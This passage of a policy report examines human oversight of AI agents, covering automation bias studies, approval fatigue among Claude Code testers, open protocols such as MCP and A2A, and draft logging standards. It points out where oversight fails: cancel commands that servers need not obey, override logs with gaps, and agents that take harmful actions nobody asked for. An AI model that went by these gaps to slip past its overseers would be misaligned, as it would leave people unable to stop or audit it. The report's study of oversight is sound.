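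Experts may also do better in their own jobs than experiments with volunteers suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no automation bias in four others. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the outcome and earned more by working fast. This explains some of the disagreement, but not the mammogram results, which came from radiologists doing a familiar task.

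The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took a little extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

Cardiologists did better in a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model from Google. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements. The cardiologists overseeing it identified most of the hallucinations, and AMIE corrected itself when they asked about them. The doctors and model together made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out anything they failed to notice. Even so, the trial shows that specialists can catch a model's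 mistakes when they have the patient's test results and can question the model.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

A high rate of agreement with a system's advice does not necessarily show automation bias, because the advice may be good. An overseer who accepts 95% of a system's outputs makes no mistakes if those outputs are all correct and the other 5% are all wrong. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses the rate of agreement to measure automation bias. Its cases varied the prisoner's sex and race, whether they had reoffended, what the AI recommended and how biased it was.

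A more precise measure counts how often a person reaches the right answer and then abandons it for the machine's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, calls these cases negative consultations. Counting them requires a record of people's answers before they saw the advice, which most workplace software does not keep.

### When people and AI do better together

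*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

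The average combines opposite results. Adding the AI improved on people's performance by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, but adding people reduced the AI's performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

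One experiment used the same design and the same AI accuracy for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. The AI improved people's accuracy on hotel reviews by 14 percentage points, but adding people to oversee the AI on that task would have lowered accuracy by four points.

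For an override, the comparison with the AI alone matters most, because the question is whether to add a person to a system that could run without one. The results suggest that overseers are most useful when they have information the system lacks. The models tested are now more than three years old, and as models have improved, people probably reduce accuracy on more tasks. An override also has uses besides improving accuracy. Most of these experiments asked people to judge one case at a time, while a person who stops a runaway agent may prevent thousands of errors with one action.

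### Judges and child-welfare staff

In real workplaces, people sometimes ignore an algorithm. Stevenson (2018) studied judges in Kentucky who received recommendations from a tool that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the judges adjusted their decisions to the tool at first, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. Counting overrides is not enough to determine whether this made decisions worse, because that depends on whether the judges or the tool was right when they disagreed.

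Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode their software more selectively. The software gives each report of suspected abuse or neglect a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, discusses research that found staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This fits the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments, since staff could draw on the caller's account, while the software used only government records.

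### Approval fatigue

Coding agents provide unusually good data on approvals because they request so many. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before taking actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users were careless.

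Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment and replaced one approval request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and no dangerous command ran. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is due to approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many requests stop reading them.

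An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the check had allowed. If the company had required approval from both, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a human reviewer to the check would have raised the catch rate by just over half a percentage point.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to make the automated check its default. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. But the bias would have to be very large for 13.6% to be consistent with good oversight. The article doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the check blocked in the experiment, so readers can't use it to complete the override calculation.

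Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between manual approval and the automated check themselves, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

Many users had already stopped reviewing individual commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing permissions, nearly all of them broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users were much more demanding about the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, and rejected 39% of them. Some of these rejections must have been about taste rather than safety, but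 they suggest that people do read proposals worth their attention.

As users gain experience with an AI agent, they move from approving each step to watching it work. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study from February 2026. Notes on the study at jc-aiwiki put the share at more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, and report that the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. These experienced users were still supervising, but the figures do not measure whether they interrupted in time or for good reason.

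### The case against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that they rest on an untested assumption that people can do the job, when the evidence suggested that they mostly cannot. Yet having a human reviewer makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a system that it would otherwise have had to defend on its merits. When the system causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer.

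*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, cites Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the role they perform worst. Working conditions make monitoring harder. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green telling the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. A clerk checking all 400 of the invoice agent's daily decisions in an eight-hour shift would have 72 seconds for each, without a break.

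*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator nearest to an accident can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the available readings misled operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

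The operators' override made the accident much worse, which Elish does not deny. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The case also shows the danger of giving people a powerful override without the information they need to use it well, since the plant might have recovered on its own if the operators had left the pumps alone.

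Green wants institutions to take responsibility for oversight, but he does not conclude that people should lose the power to override. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. For example, if a system had a 5% error rate, the agency would have to show how many of those errors caseworkers catch and how many correct decisions they change to wrong ones, not just that a caseworker checks every decision.

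### The Minab school strike

The dispute over a missile strike in Iran shows how hard it can be to tell a machine's failure from its users' failure. On February 28, 2026, the opening day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. American databases still listed the site as a military facility. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review said that some military staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, and had expected it to flag outdated records. It was unclear why they expected this.

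Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault and that it was not responsible for the underlying data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* likewise cites sources who blame people. These accounts are partly compatible. If staff skipped a check because they thought the software performed it, people made the mistake, and it was an omission error of the kind automation bias produces. But Torpey also describes old satellite images, an analyst's warning that never reached the targeting database, and a pace of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by November 26 (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), so outsiders cannot tell how much over-reliance contributed.

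### Whether better conditions change the result

Defenders of oversight can reply that Green describes oversight done badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats poor oversight as a problem of organisational design. Overseers should know that they are allowed to override the system, practise on cases it is known to have got wrong, and see how confident it is and what its limits are. An employer that measures throughput should also make sure that overriding the system does not harm anyone's career.

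Training and experience reduced automation bias in both breast-imaging studies. But even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, so an employer cannot eliminate the bias through training. The Allegheny staff used their override even when it required a supervisor's approval, though the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that people would use an override more if it took less effort.

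Giving people more time to decide may not help them use an override well. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, and the effect may depend on the task. The number of decisions may matter more than the time available for each, since Anthropic's testers grew less careful as the number of requests grew.

Giving overseers more information has the weakest support. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the parole experiment, explanations of fairness reportedly made decisions fairer, which is a different aim from catching more errors. An explanation is probably most useful when it gives the overseer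 something to check, such as the invoice line from which the agent took the amount.

The defenders are therefore right that oversight can work, as it did for the cardiologists, but it does so only under demanding conditions, and an employer may not know whether it has met them. So Green's main demand still holds: whoever relies on an overseer should have to show that the overseer catches errors.

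### Designing the overseer's job

The most valuable change is probably to have people review fewer decisions, which helps even if they get no better at reviewing. Suppose an automated check picks out the 100 most doubtful of the invoice agent's 1,000 decisions, and these include 40 of the 50 errors. A clerk who still catches 60% of the errors they see will remove 24. The clerk will also wrongly reverse 4% of the 60 correct decisions, which adds two or three errors. About 28 errors remain, compared with 58 when the same clerk reviewed everything, because the clerk now sees only 60 correct decisions instead of 950 and so wrongly reverses far fewer.

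The result depends on how well the check picks out errors. If it picked 100 decisions at random, they would include about five errors, and the clerk would do slightly more harm than good. With these numbers, the review is worthwhile only if the 100 decisions include at least seven of the 50 errors. The clerk should also review a few decisions that the check passed, because otherwise nobody will notice errors that it repeatedly misses.

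When an agent works in many steps, a company can require a person to approve the plan and the few irreversible actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details, and let software check the rest. Fewer approval requests also mean less waiting. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* reports that Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, but liked and trusted this design less. The clerk could type in the amount and bank details from the invoice before the software shows the agent's version. Doing this for every invoice would remove most of the benefit of having an agent, so the company might require it only for large payments and new suppliers. The software could also record how often the clerk abandoned a right answer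 for the agent's wrong one, and how often the agent corrected the clerk's mistake, which most workplaces have no record of.

Rejecting an output should take no more effort than accepting it. If approval takes one click but rejection requires a form with six fields, the form will discourage corrections. A company can ask for the reason in one short line, or collect it later from a sample of cases. It should also leave rejections out of any measure of a clerk's speed.

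Practice should include cases where the agent makes a plausible mistake. A trainer might show the clerk an invoice whose amount and supplier match the purchase order but whose bank account changed the day before. Practice should also include unusual invoices that the agent handled correctly, such as a genuine one from a supplier that has just moved banks. Someone who practises only on errors may learn to reject anything odd, and so reverse more of the agent's correct decisions.

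A company can measure whether any of this works by planting test errors. Anthropic's experiment is a good model because the testers saw a realistic request but approving it did nothing. The invoice company could also put the false duplicates from its drills into the clerk's everyday queue, as long as software keeps them from reaching the bank. The company should tell staff that such tests happen, but not when. The evidence shows that planted errors can reveal poor oversight, not that they fix it, although knowing that any invoice may be a test might help keep people alert.

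A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If the clerk catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. The company should spread the tests across the day to detect any decline like the one among Anthropic's testers. If the clerk catches most of the errors in the morning and few by late afternoon, shortening the queue would be a better remedy than reprimanding the clerk.

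## What open data protocols add and how to specify them

A company can measure how well its clerks use an override only if its software records what they did. This is easy when one supplier makes the whole system, but the invoice company's agent, accounts software and bank connection come from three suppliers, and each keeps a separate log in its own format. An open data protocol should let the company combine these records. Makers of building controls and cars have used open formats for decades, so there is already evidence for some of the expected gains, but most have not yet been shown for AI agents.

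### One screen for systems from several makers

Suppose a company runs agents from four makers and wants three programs to read their events: the overseer's screen, a security monitor and an archive. With private formats, its engineers may have to build 12 connections, one for each pair. With a shared format, each of the seven programs needs only one. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council in the United States, calls the work of connecting every pair the "N×M integration tax".

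BACnet, an open protocol that American heating and ventilation engineers published in 1995, already lets building managers read and command fans, boilers and lights from competing makers from one workstation. It also settles conflicts between commands. A fan's on/off output can have 16 slots, with slot 1 ranked highest. People and programs write their commands into different slots, and the fan follows the command in the highest-priority filled slot. The standard reserves slot 1 for manual life-safety commands and slot 8 for a human operator, while timetable commands usually go in a lower-priority slot. A caretaker's "off" therefore overrides the timetable's "on", and a firefighter's command overrides both. When the caretaker clears slot 8, the timetable takes over again.

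The invoice company could rank commands by source in the same way, with the agent at the bottom, the duplicate check above it, then the clerks, and the security team at the top. A clerk's pause would then hold even if another program sent the agent a command to resume.

In BACnet's shared format, the list of slots shows which command is in force, but not who gave it or why. Caretakers also sometimes forget to clear a manual command, so a fan can run every night for months. An override of an AI agent should therefore record who gave it, the reason and a date for review.

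A shared format doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. If one maker labels every blocked email "critical" and another reserves the word for financial losses, the overseer's screen will show the wrong alerts first. Makers of AI agents do not yet agree on such labels or on a common stop command, so a single screen from which a person can watch and stop every agent is expected but does not yet exist.

### Taking over a half-finished task

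A clerk who takes over a batch of 40 payments needs to know which ones the bank has already received. An open protocol can require every supplier to put this information in the same place.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed to connect AI applications to outside tools and data, does part of this. With its *Tasks* extension for long jobs, a tool reports whether a job is working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled, and when that status last changed. But the tool reports "working" whether it has sent one payment or 39. The protocol also allows an optional message with more detail, so the company has to specify that the tool must send one with the number of payments sent and a list of them.

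Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025 to let agents give each other tasks, is designed to reveal less. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that agents can work together without access to each other's internal state. This protects suppliers' secrets, but a person who takes over from such an agent has only the information it reported. Researchers have yet to establish whether either protocol helps people take over faster or with fewer mistakes.

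### Reconstructing an incident

Cars are the best precedent for this gain. Since 2006, a US rule has specified what a car's event data recorder must store if the manufacturer fits one, including speed, braking and seat-belt use just before a crash. The manufacturer must also make sure a tool for reading the data is on sale, so investigators do not depend on the manufacturer's goodwill.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, is closer to what AI designers need because it covers overrides. The car must record each time the system switches on or asks the driver to take over, and each time the driver overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating. Each entry includes the reason, the date, the time to within a second and the software version, so an investigator can find out whether the person or the system was driving at a given moment. But the entry does not show whether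 the driver turned the wheel in response to a danger or by accident.

Several companies often log the same AI agent's actions, and an investigator has to put the entries in order. Suppose an agent sends its last payment at 10:03:10 and a clerk stops payments at 10:03:25. If the agent's clock runs 30 seconds fast, its log will show the payment at 10:03:40, as if the agent had ignored the stop. A specification should set a maximum clock error and give each task an identifier that appears in every log.

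Even a shared format would not have let Hugging Face's staff identify whose agents were behind the July break-in, because an intruder can label its traffic falsely or not at all. Open protocols help most when the companies involved want to find out what happened.

### Comparing incidents across firms

A fault that occurs once at each of 50 companies may look like bad luck to all of them. If they describe it the same way, a regulator or supplier can see the pattern. At present, even the facts of a single event can be hard to establish. A common form with a field for the number of emails the agent deleted could have settled the disagreement over the OpenClaw case.

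The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of automated cars on a common form since 2021, and it publishes the results. Outsiders can use the data to look for patterns across companies, but NHTSA warns that the totals are not adjusted for how far each company's cars drive. Override totals have the same limitation if they are reported without the number of actions. A company with ten overrides in 100,000 actions has fewer overrides than one with 30 in a million, but its rate is more than three times as high.

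Override rates can mislead as well. For years California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their "disengagements", most of which were takeovers by a test driver. Companies differed in what they counted, and one that told its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt could look worse than one that took more risks. Regulators should not rank companies by number of overrides, because that would reward those whose staff rarely step in.

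Reporting formats for AI incidents are newer. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common framework in February 2025, and the European Commission issued a draft form for serious incidents that September. The form can collect only what the law counts, however. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
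- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition leaves out near misses. Suppose software in a gas network is about to cut off a town and an engineer overrides it with seconds to spare. Because the override prevented any harm, the provider has no serious incident to report and the event stays out of the statistics, even though the next engineer may be slower. The word "irreversible" could create another gap, because a long blackout may not qualify if engineers eventually restore the supply.

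The OECD's terminology covers such events by separating incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots since 1976, giving airlines and regulators a chance to fix problems before they kill anyone. AI companies could set up a similar system without waiting for a change in the law. For now, regulators often have to ask one company at a time. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

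### Moving to a fallback supplier

If the invoice agent connects to the accounts software through an open protocol, another supplier's agent can use the same connection. Switching models is already routine in some products. Moure and colleagues cite applications such as the code editor Cursor, which lets users choose among several companies' models, and OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch models according to price or features.

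They also describe a case that shows why a fallback matters. Anthropic temporarily cut off the coding application Windsurf's direct access to Claude models when OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic had created an open protocol for connecting tools, but the protocol gave Windsurf no right to use Anthropic's models.

Replacing a whole agent in an emergency is harder than changing the model behind it. The invoice agent has instructions, permissions and a memory of past decisions, such as which suppliers send one bill in two parts. MCP can connect a new agent to the accounts software, but it does not yet have a standard way to transfer that memory. The company should therefore export the instructions and memory regularly. It should also test the fallback agent each month on 50 old invoices whose correct handling is already known, because otherwise it is only assuming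 that it can switch agents quickly.

### The draft logging standards

Two draft standards deal specifically with AI system logs. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes what a logging system should be able to do. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the AI Act's duty to keep logs.

On June 5, 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment, according to Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, gives the planned title as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but the catalogue entry for the European edition has a publication date of June 14, 2027. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on October 19 the Commission announced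 the first AI Act standard to carry a presumption of conformity, but it covers quality management rather than logging.

#### What ISO/IEC 24970 covers

iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* includes much of the November 2025 draft. It groups the events that trigger a log entry under three headings. Operation covers events such as software errors, unusual inputs and users' requests. Automated monitoring covers signs of an attack, unwanted bias or a drop in the model's accuracy. Human oversight covers manual interventions and audits. An entry can include a time, a source, an event code, the data themselves and a level of severity, and the draft gives a "user override event" as an example of a code.

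VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineers' association, lists what the draft required logs to contain at the end of 2025. A log had to give details of each error, including its code, severity and impact, and show how the system responded, for example by retrying, switching to a fallback or alerting someone. It also had to record times, the components involved and, where privacy allowed, the users.

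These fields suit a software failure better than a human override. If the agent pays the wrong supplier without any technical fault, there is no error code to record. A company that relies on this list should add fields for what the agent proposed and what the clerk did instead.

The draft more helpfully defines a "controller" as an authorised person, or another external agent, that watches a system's output and corrects it. A "control point" is a part of the system's interface where the controller can do so, such as a function or a physical switch. For the invoice agent, a clerk is a controller and the "payments paused" setting in the accounts software is a control point. Because a controller may also be a program, an entry that records only "controller intervened" does not prove that a person intervened.

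The draft also distinguishes taking control from using it. In a "transfer of control", one controller releases the control points and another takes them over, but the new controller may not have acted yet. If a clerk takes over at 10:05 and first does something at 10:20, a good log records both times, so that readers can see that nobody was steering for the 15 minutes in between.

Outsiders may see the logs only if they have permission and can guarantee to keep the logs secure and confidential and to delete them when no longer needed. An auditor or a fallback supplier could meet these conditions, but the company would have to arrange the supplier's permission before an emergency.

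ISO/IEC 24970 prescribes no fixed log format, though its annex includes a sample data structure that companies may adapt. Two suppliers could therefore both follow the standard and still be unable to read each other's logs without a translation program, so a buyer should specify a format as well as the standard.

#### What the European draft adds

The May 2026 text of prEN 18229-1 is for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It makes some or all of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 part of its own requirements, so a provider will probably need both documents. Its contents follow the purposes of logging under the AI Act: analysing dangerous situations, spotting major changes to a system, monitoring it after sale and helping the deployer watch it in use. It also calls for providers to keep reassessing which events they log. A separate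 part covers recording who reviewed a match in biometric identification.

### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides an open format that software companies already use widely to follow a request through many programs. It records each step with a start time, an end time, an identifier for the whole request and a reference to the step that caused it. Its conventions for generative AI add standard names for details such as the model, the tool an agent called and the amount of text processed. If the agent, the accounts software and the bank connection all pass on the same identifier, an investigator can follow one invoice from email to payment without matching timestamps by hand.

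The format is mainly for programmers who want to find slow or failing steps. In 2025 the project still labelled its AI conventions as in development, and they had no standard name for a human override, so a company had to add its own. They also left out the text of prompts and answers by default, which protects privacy but may hide the sentence in an invoice that misled the agent.

Many companies keep only a random sample of these records to save storage. If they keep one request in 100, they will lose about 99% of their override records. They should therefore keep the record of every request that involves an override and sample only the rest.

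### Whether a cancel command has to work

Some protocols carry commands as well as data. In MCP, the AI application is the "client" and the program that gives it access to a tool is the "server". After the invoice agent's application sends the accounts software a request, the application can send another message to cancel it.

The accounts software does not always have to comply. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends but does not require that a server stop the work and free the resources it was using. The server may ignore the cancellation message if it does not recognise the request, has already finished the work or cannot cancel it. When client and server communicate over the web, closing the connection also counts as a cancellation, which is useful if the client crashes.

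A bigger problem for an overseer is who can send the command. A client may cancel only its own requests, so the agent's application can stop a tool, but a clerk at a separate screen cannot use the command to stop the agent. If the application is malfunctioning, it may never send the command.

The rules for long jobs are weaker still. A server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work", according to the Model Context Protocol text on tasks. The task may continue after the acknowledgement and even finish normally. Meanwhile, the client may delete its record of the task as soon as it requests cancellation. This is harmless for a weather forecast, but a company that did it with a batch of payments could believe it had stopped them while the bank was still receiving them. The company's software should keep checking the task's status until the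 task ends, then compare the result with the bank's records.

Stopping a running tool also depends on the tool's programmer. Model Context Protocol's C# toolkit passes a cancellation signal to the tool, but the tool stops only if its code responds to the signal.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees both protocols, explains that a revision in July 2026 also removed the command that listed tasks. Without that command, an overseer who has lost the tasks' identifiers cannot use the extension to find out what is running, or to cancel it, because a client needs a task's identifier to cancel it. The company should save each identifier outside the agent as soon as the task starts.

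A2A has a similar command, CancelTask. The receiving agent must try to stop the task, but the protocol does not guarantee success. If the task has already ended, the caller receives an error, called "TaskNotCancelable" in Oracle's *A2A Protocol*. An error is better than silence because the caller learns that the command changed nothing.

These rules are weak for good reason. No protocol can make a program recall an email it has sent, and an abrupt halt can do more damage than letting a short job finish. But a protocol could still require the program to report accurately whether it stopped. The invoice company's contract might require a reply within two seconds that gives one of three results: stopped, finished first or unable to stop. If the reply is "unable to stop", or doesn't arrive, the company can still use the pause setting in its accounts software.

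### A sample record of an override

Suppose the invoice agent is sending a batch of 40 payments, one every ten seconds, when the duplicate check raises an alert. A clerk looks at it and pauses all payments. The accounts software, which the agent cannot edit, could write this record:

| Field | Sample value | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | Override record 1.0 | Software can still read old records after the format changes |
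| Record ID | OV-2026-0417 | Later records can refer to this one |
| Task ID | Batch-1203-A | The agent's, accounts software's and bank's logs all use it |
| System | Invoice agent 4.2, with its model and settings versions | Investigators can test the same version |
| Type | Stop | It separates stops from rejections and takeovers |
| Controller | Person: clerk 17, accounts team | It shows that a human acted, and in what role |
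| Control point | "Payments paused" setting in the accounts software | It shows which control the clerk used |
| Scope | All new payments; the agent may still read invoices | The next clerk knows what is still running |
| Trigger | Duplicate alert D-88 | It links the override to the warning |
| Reason | Two payments of €4,000 to Miller Ltd | A reviewer can check the decision |
| Alert time | 2026-12-03T10:01:30Z | It starts the clock on the human response |
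| Command time | 2026-12-03T10:03:25Z | It shows when the clerk acted |
| Effect time | 2026-12-03T10:03:40Z | It shows when the last payment reached the bank |
| Actions after the command | 2 payments, already on their way | It measures what the stop failed to catch |
| State | 23 payments at the bank, 17 unsent, list attached | Whoever takes over can avoid paying twice |
| Fallback | Clerk 22 pays the urgent bills | It shows who is responsible now |
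| Check | The bank's records matched the list at 10:12 | It confirms that the stop worked |

The three times show that the clerk took 1 minute 55 seconds to respond to the alert and that the stop took another 15 seconds to take full effect. The "Z" means that the times are in Coordinated Universal Time, so they are unambiguous even if the bank's server is in another time zone.

Two more records should follow. One lists the people who approved the restart. In the other, a reviewer notes whether the clerk was right to stop the payments, so that the company can calculate how often its overrides help. Both should be new entries that refer to the original record, so that nobody has to alter it.

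Before buying an agent, a company can test the supplier's promises by triggering a harmless override, exporting the record without the supplier's help and checking whether another company's software reads it correctly. The contract should list the control points and require the supplier to give notice before changing the record's format.

### Whether open protocols prevent lock-in

A company locked in to a supplier will hesitate to stop that supplier's agent, even when the override works perfectly. In the earlier calculation, the invoice company should have paused the agent whenever the chance of a real fault exceeded 2.4%. If the company has no workable fallback and a needless pause costs €5,000 rather than €500, that threshold rises to 20%.

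Moure and colleagues argue that open protocols can prevent this dependence. They expect that as models become more alike, companies will compete through the data they hold about each user, such as past conversations, files and preferences. Better data produce better answers, which attract more users and so more data. A user who switches companies has to start again without that data. An open protocol lets the data move between applications, so companies have to keep users by serving them well.

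Companies have adopted the protocol. By August 2025 there were well over 5,000 MCP servers, and OpenAI and Google had announced support. But adoption doesn't show that customers can leave. Moure and colleagues point out that the web and email both run on open protocols, yet Google came to dominate browsers and email. They also think MCP may be strengthening the largest chatbots, which can now reach more tools and data.

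#### Adopting the format and withholding the data

A firm can support an open protocol and still decide how much data to send through it. Moure and colleagues report that Slack, Reddit and Meta had restricted outside access to their data, and that OpenAI did not let other developers read ChatGPT's memory of a user, even if the user agreed. An AI supplier could likewise export the time of every override but withhold what the agent had proposed.

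They recommend legal rights of access for this reason, and banking offers some evidence that such rights can work. EU law requires banks to give licensed companies free, real-time access to customers' account data and lets those companies start payments on a customer's behalf. In the United States, banks and financial technology firms agreed on a voluntary format that covers 660 types of data and serves 114 million customer connections, though it does not cover payments. Sensitive data can therefore be shared on this scale, but bank records are far more uniform than an AI agent's memory. American banks also had their own reason to agree, because outside firms would otherwise have collected the data by logging in as the customer.

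#### Freezing a poor design

Standards can also become outdated. The 2006 US rule required car recorders to store data from the five seconds before a crash. That is often too short to capture the start of the events that led to the crash, but the regulator did not extend the period to 20 seconds until it issued a new rule in December 2024.

Agent protocols have changed much faster. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) writes that almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including his own, "is now wrong at the field level". The July 2026 revision of MCP was the largest since MCP's launch, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). A law that had copied either protocol in 2025 would now force companies to maintain an obsolete design.

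Constant change also creates risks, because every new version can break a connection that somebody relies on in an emergency. MCP now has a formal policy for retiring old features. ISO/IEC 24970 avoids the problem by leaving the log format open, and its introduction states that developers cannot fully know what to log until a system is running. Without a fixed format, however, compliant logs may be incompatible with one another.

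A reasonable compromise is to fix a small core of fields and let the rest change. The core would record who intervened, when, through which control and with what effect. These fields apply equally to a fan, a car and an invoice agent, so they are unlikely to go out of date. Details of how a model works could go into optional parts with their own version numbers.

#### Who writes the standards

Unlike large companies, most smaller ones can't afford to send experts to years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that technology companies have too much weight in European work on AI standards. It found that 78 of the 143 members (55%) of the committee responsible for prEN 18229-1 represented companies or consultancies, and that almost a quarter of those worked for US companies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential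 over AI standards, warns report*).

These numbers do not prove that companies weakened any particular rule. People who build logging systems know what is feasible, and a committee without them might write a standard that nobody can follow. But it is hard for outsiders to judge whether companies weakened the rules, because they cannot see who argued for what. A complainant objected to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, that the committee's membership and minutes were not public. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to secure more openness from the standards bodies (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, November 27, 2026).

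MCP and A2A raise the same concern, since each began inside a company that sells AI models. Google's A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, joining Anthropic's MCP. Shared ownership makes it harder for one company to change a protocol to suit itself. It protects customers less where the large suppliers' interests coincide, and all of them would find a duty to obey every cancel command inconvenient.

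## Protecting the override, the data and trade secrets

If a protocol made every agent obey a cancel command, anyone able to forge the command could use it to disable a service. Event logs detailed enough for an investigator may also reveal to a rival how a product works, or to an intruder where it is weak.

### Misuse by intruders and insiders

In December 2015, intruders took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The breakers worked properly, responding to commands that appeared to come from the operators. Staff restored power within hours, partly by going to substations and closing breakers by hand.

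An intruder could use the invoice agent's pause setting in the same way. They might pause the agent and demand money to restart it, or wait until the clerks had a backlog and then submit a false invoice, hoping nobody would have time to check it. Although a paused agent does no damage itself, the pause setting needs protection because the clerks who take over may be easier to deceive.

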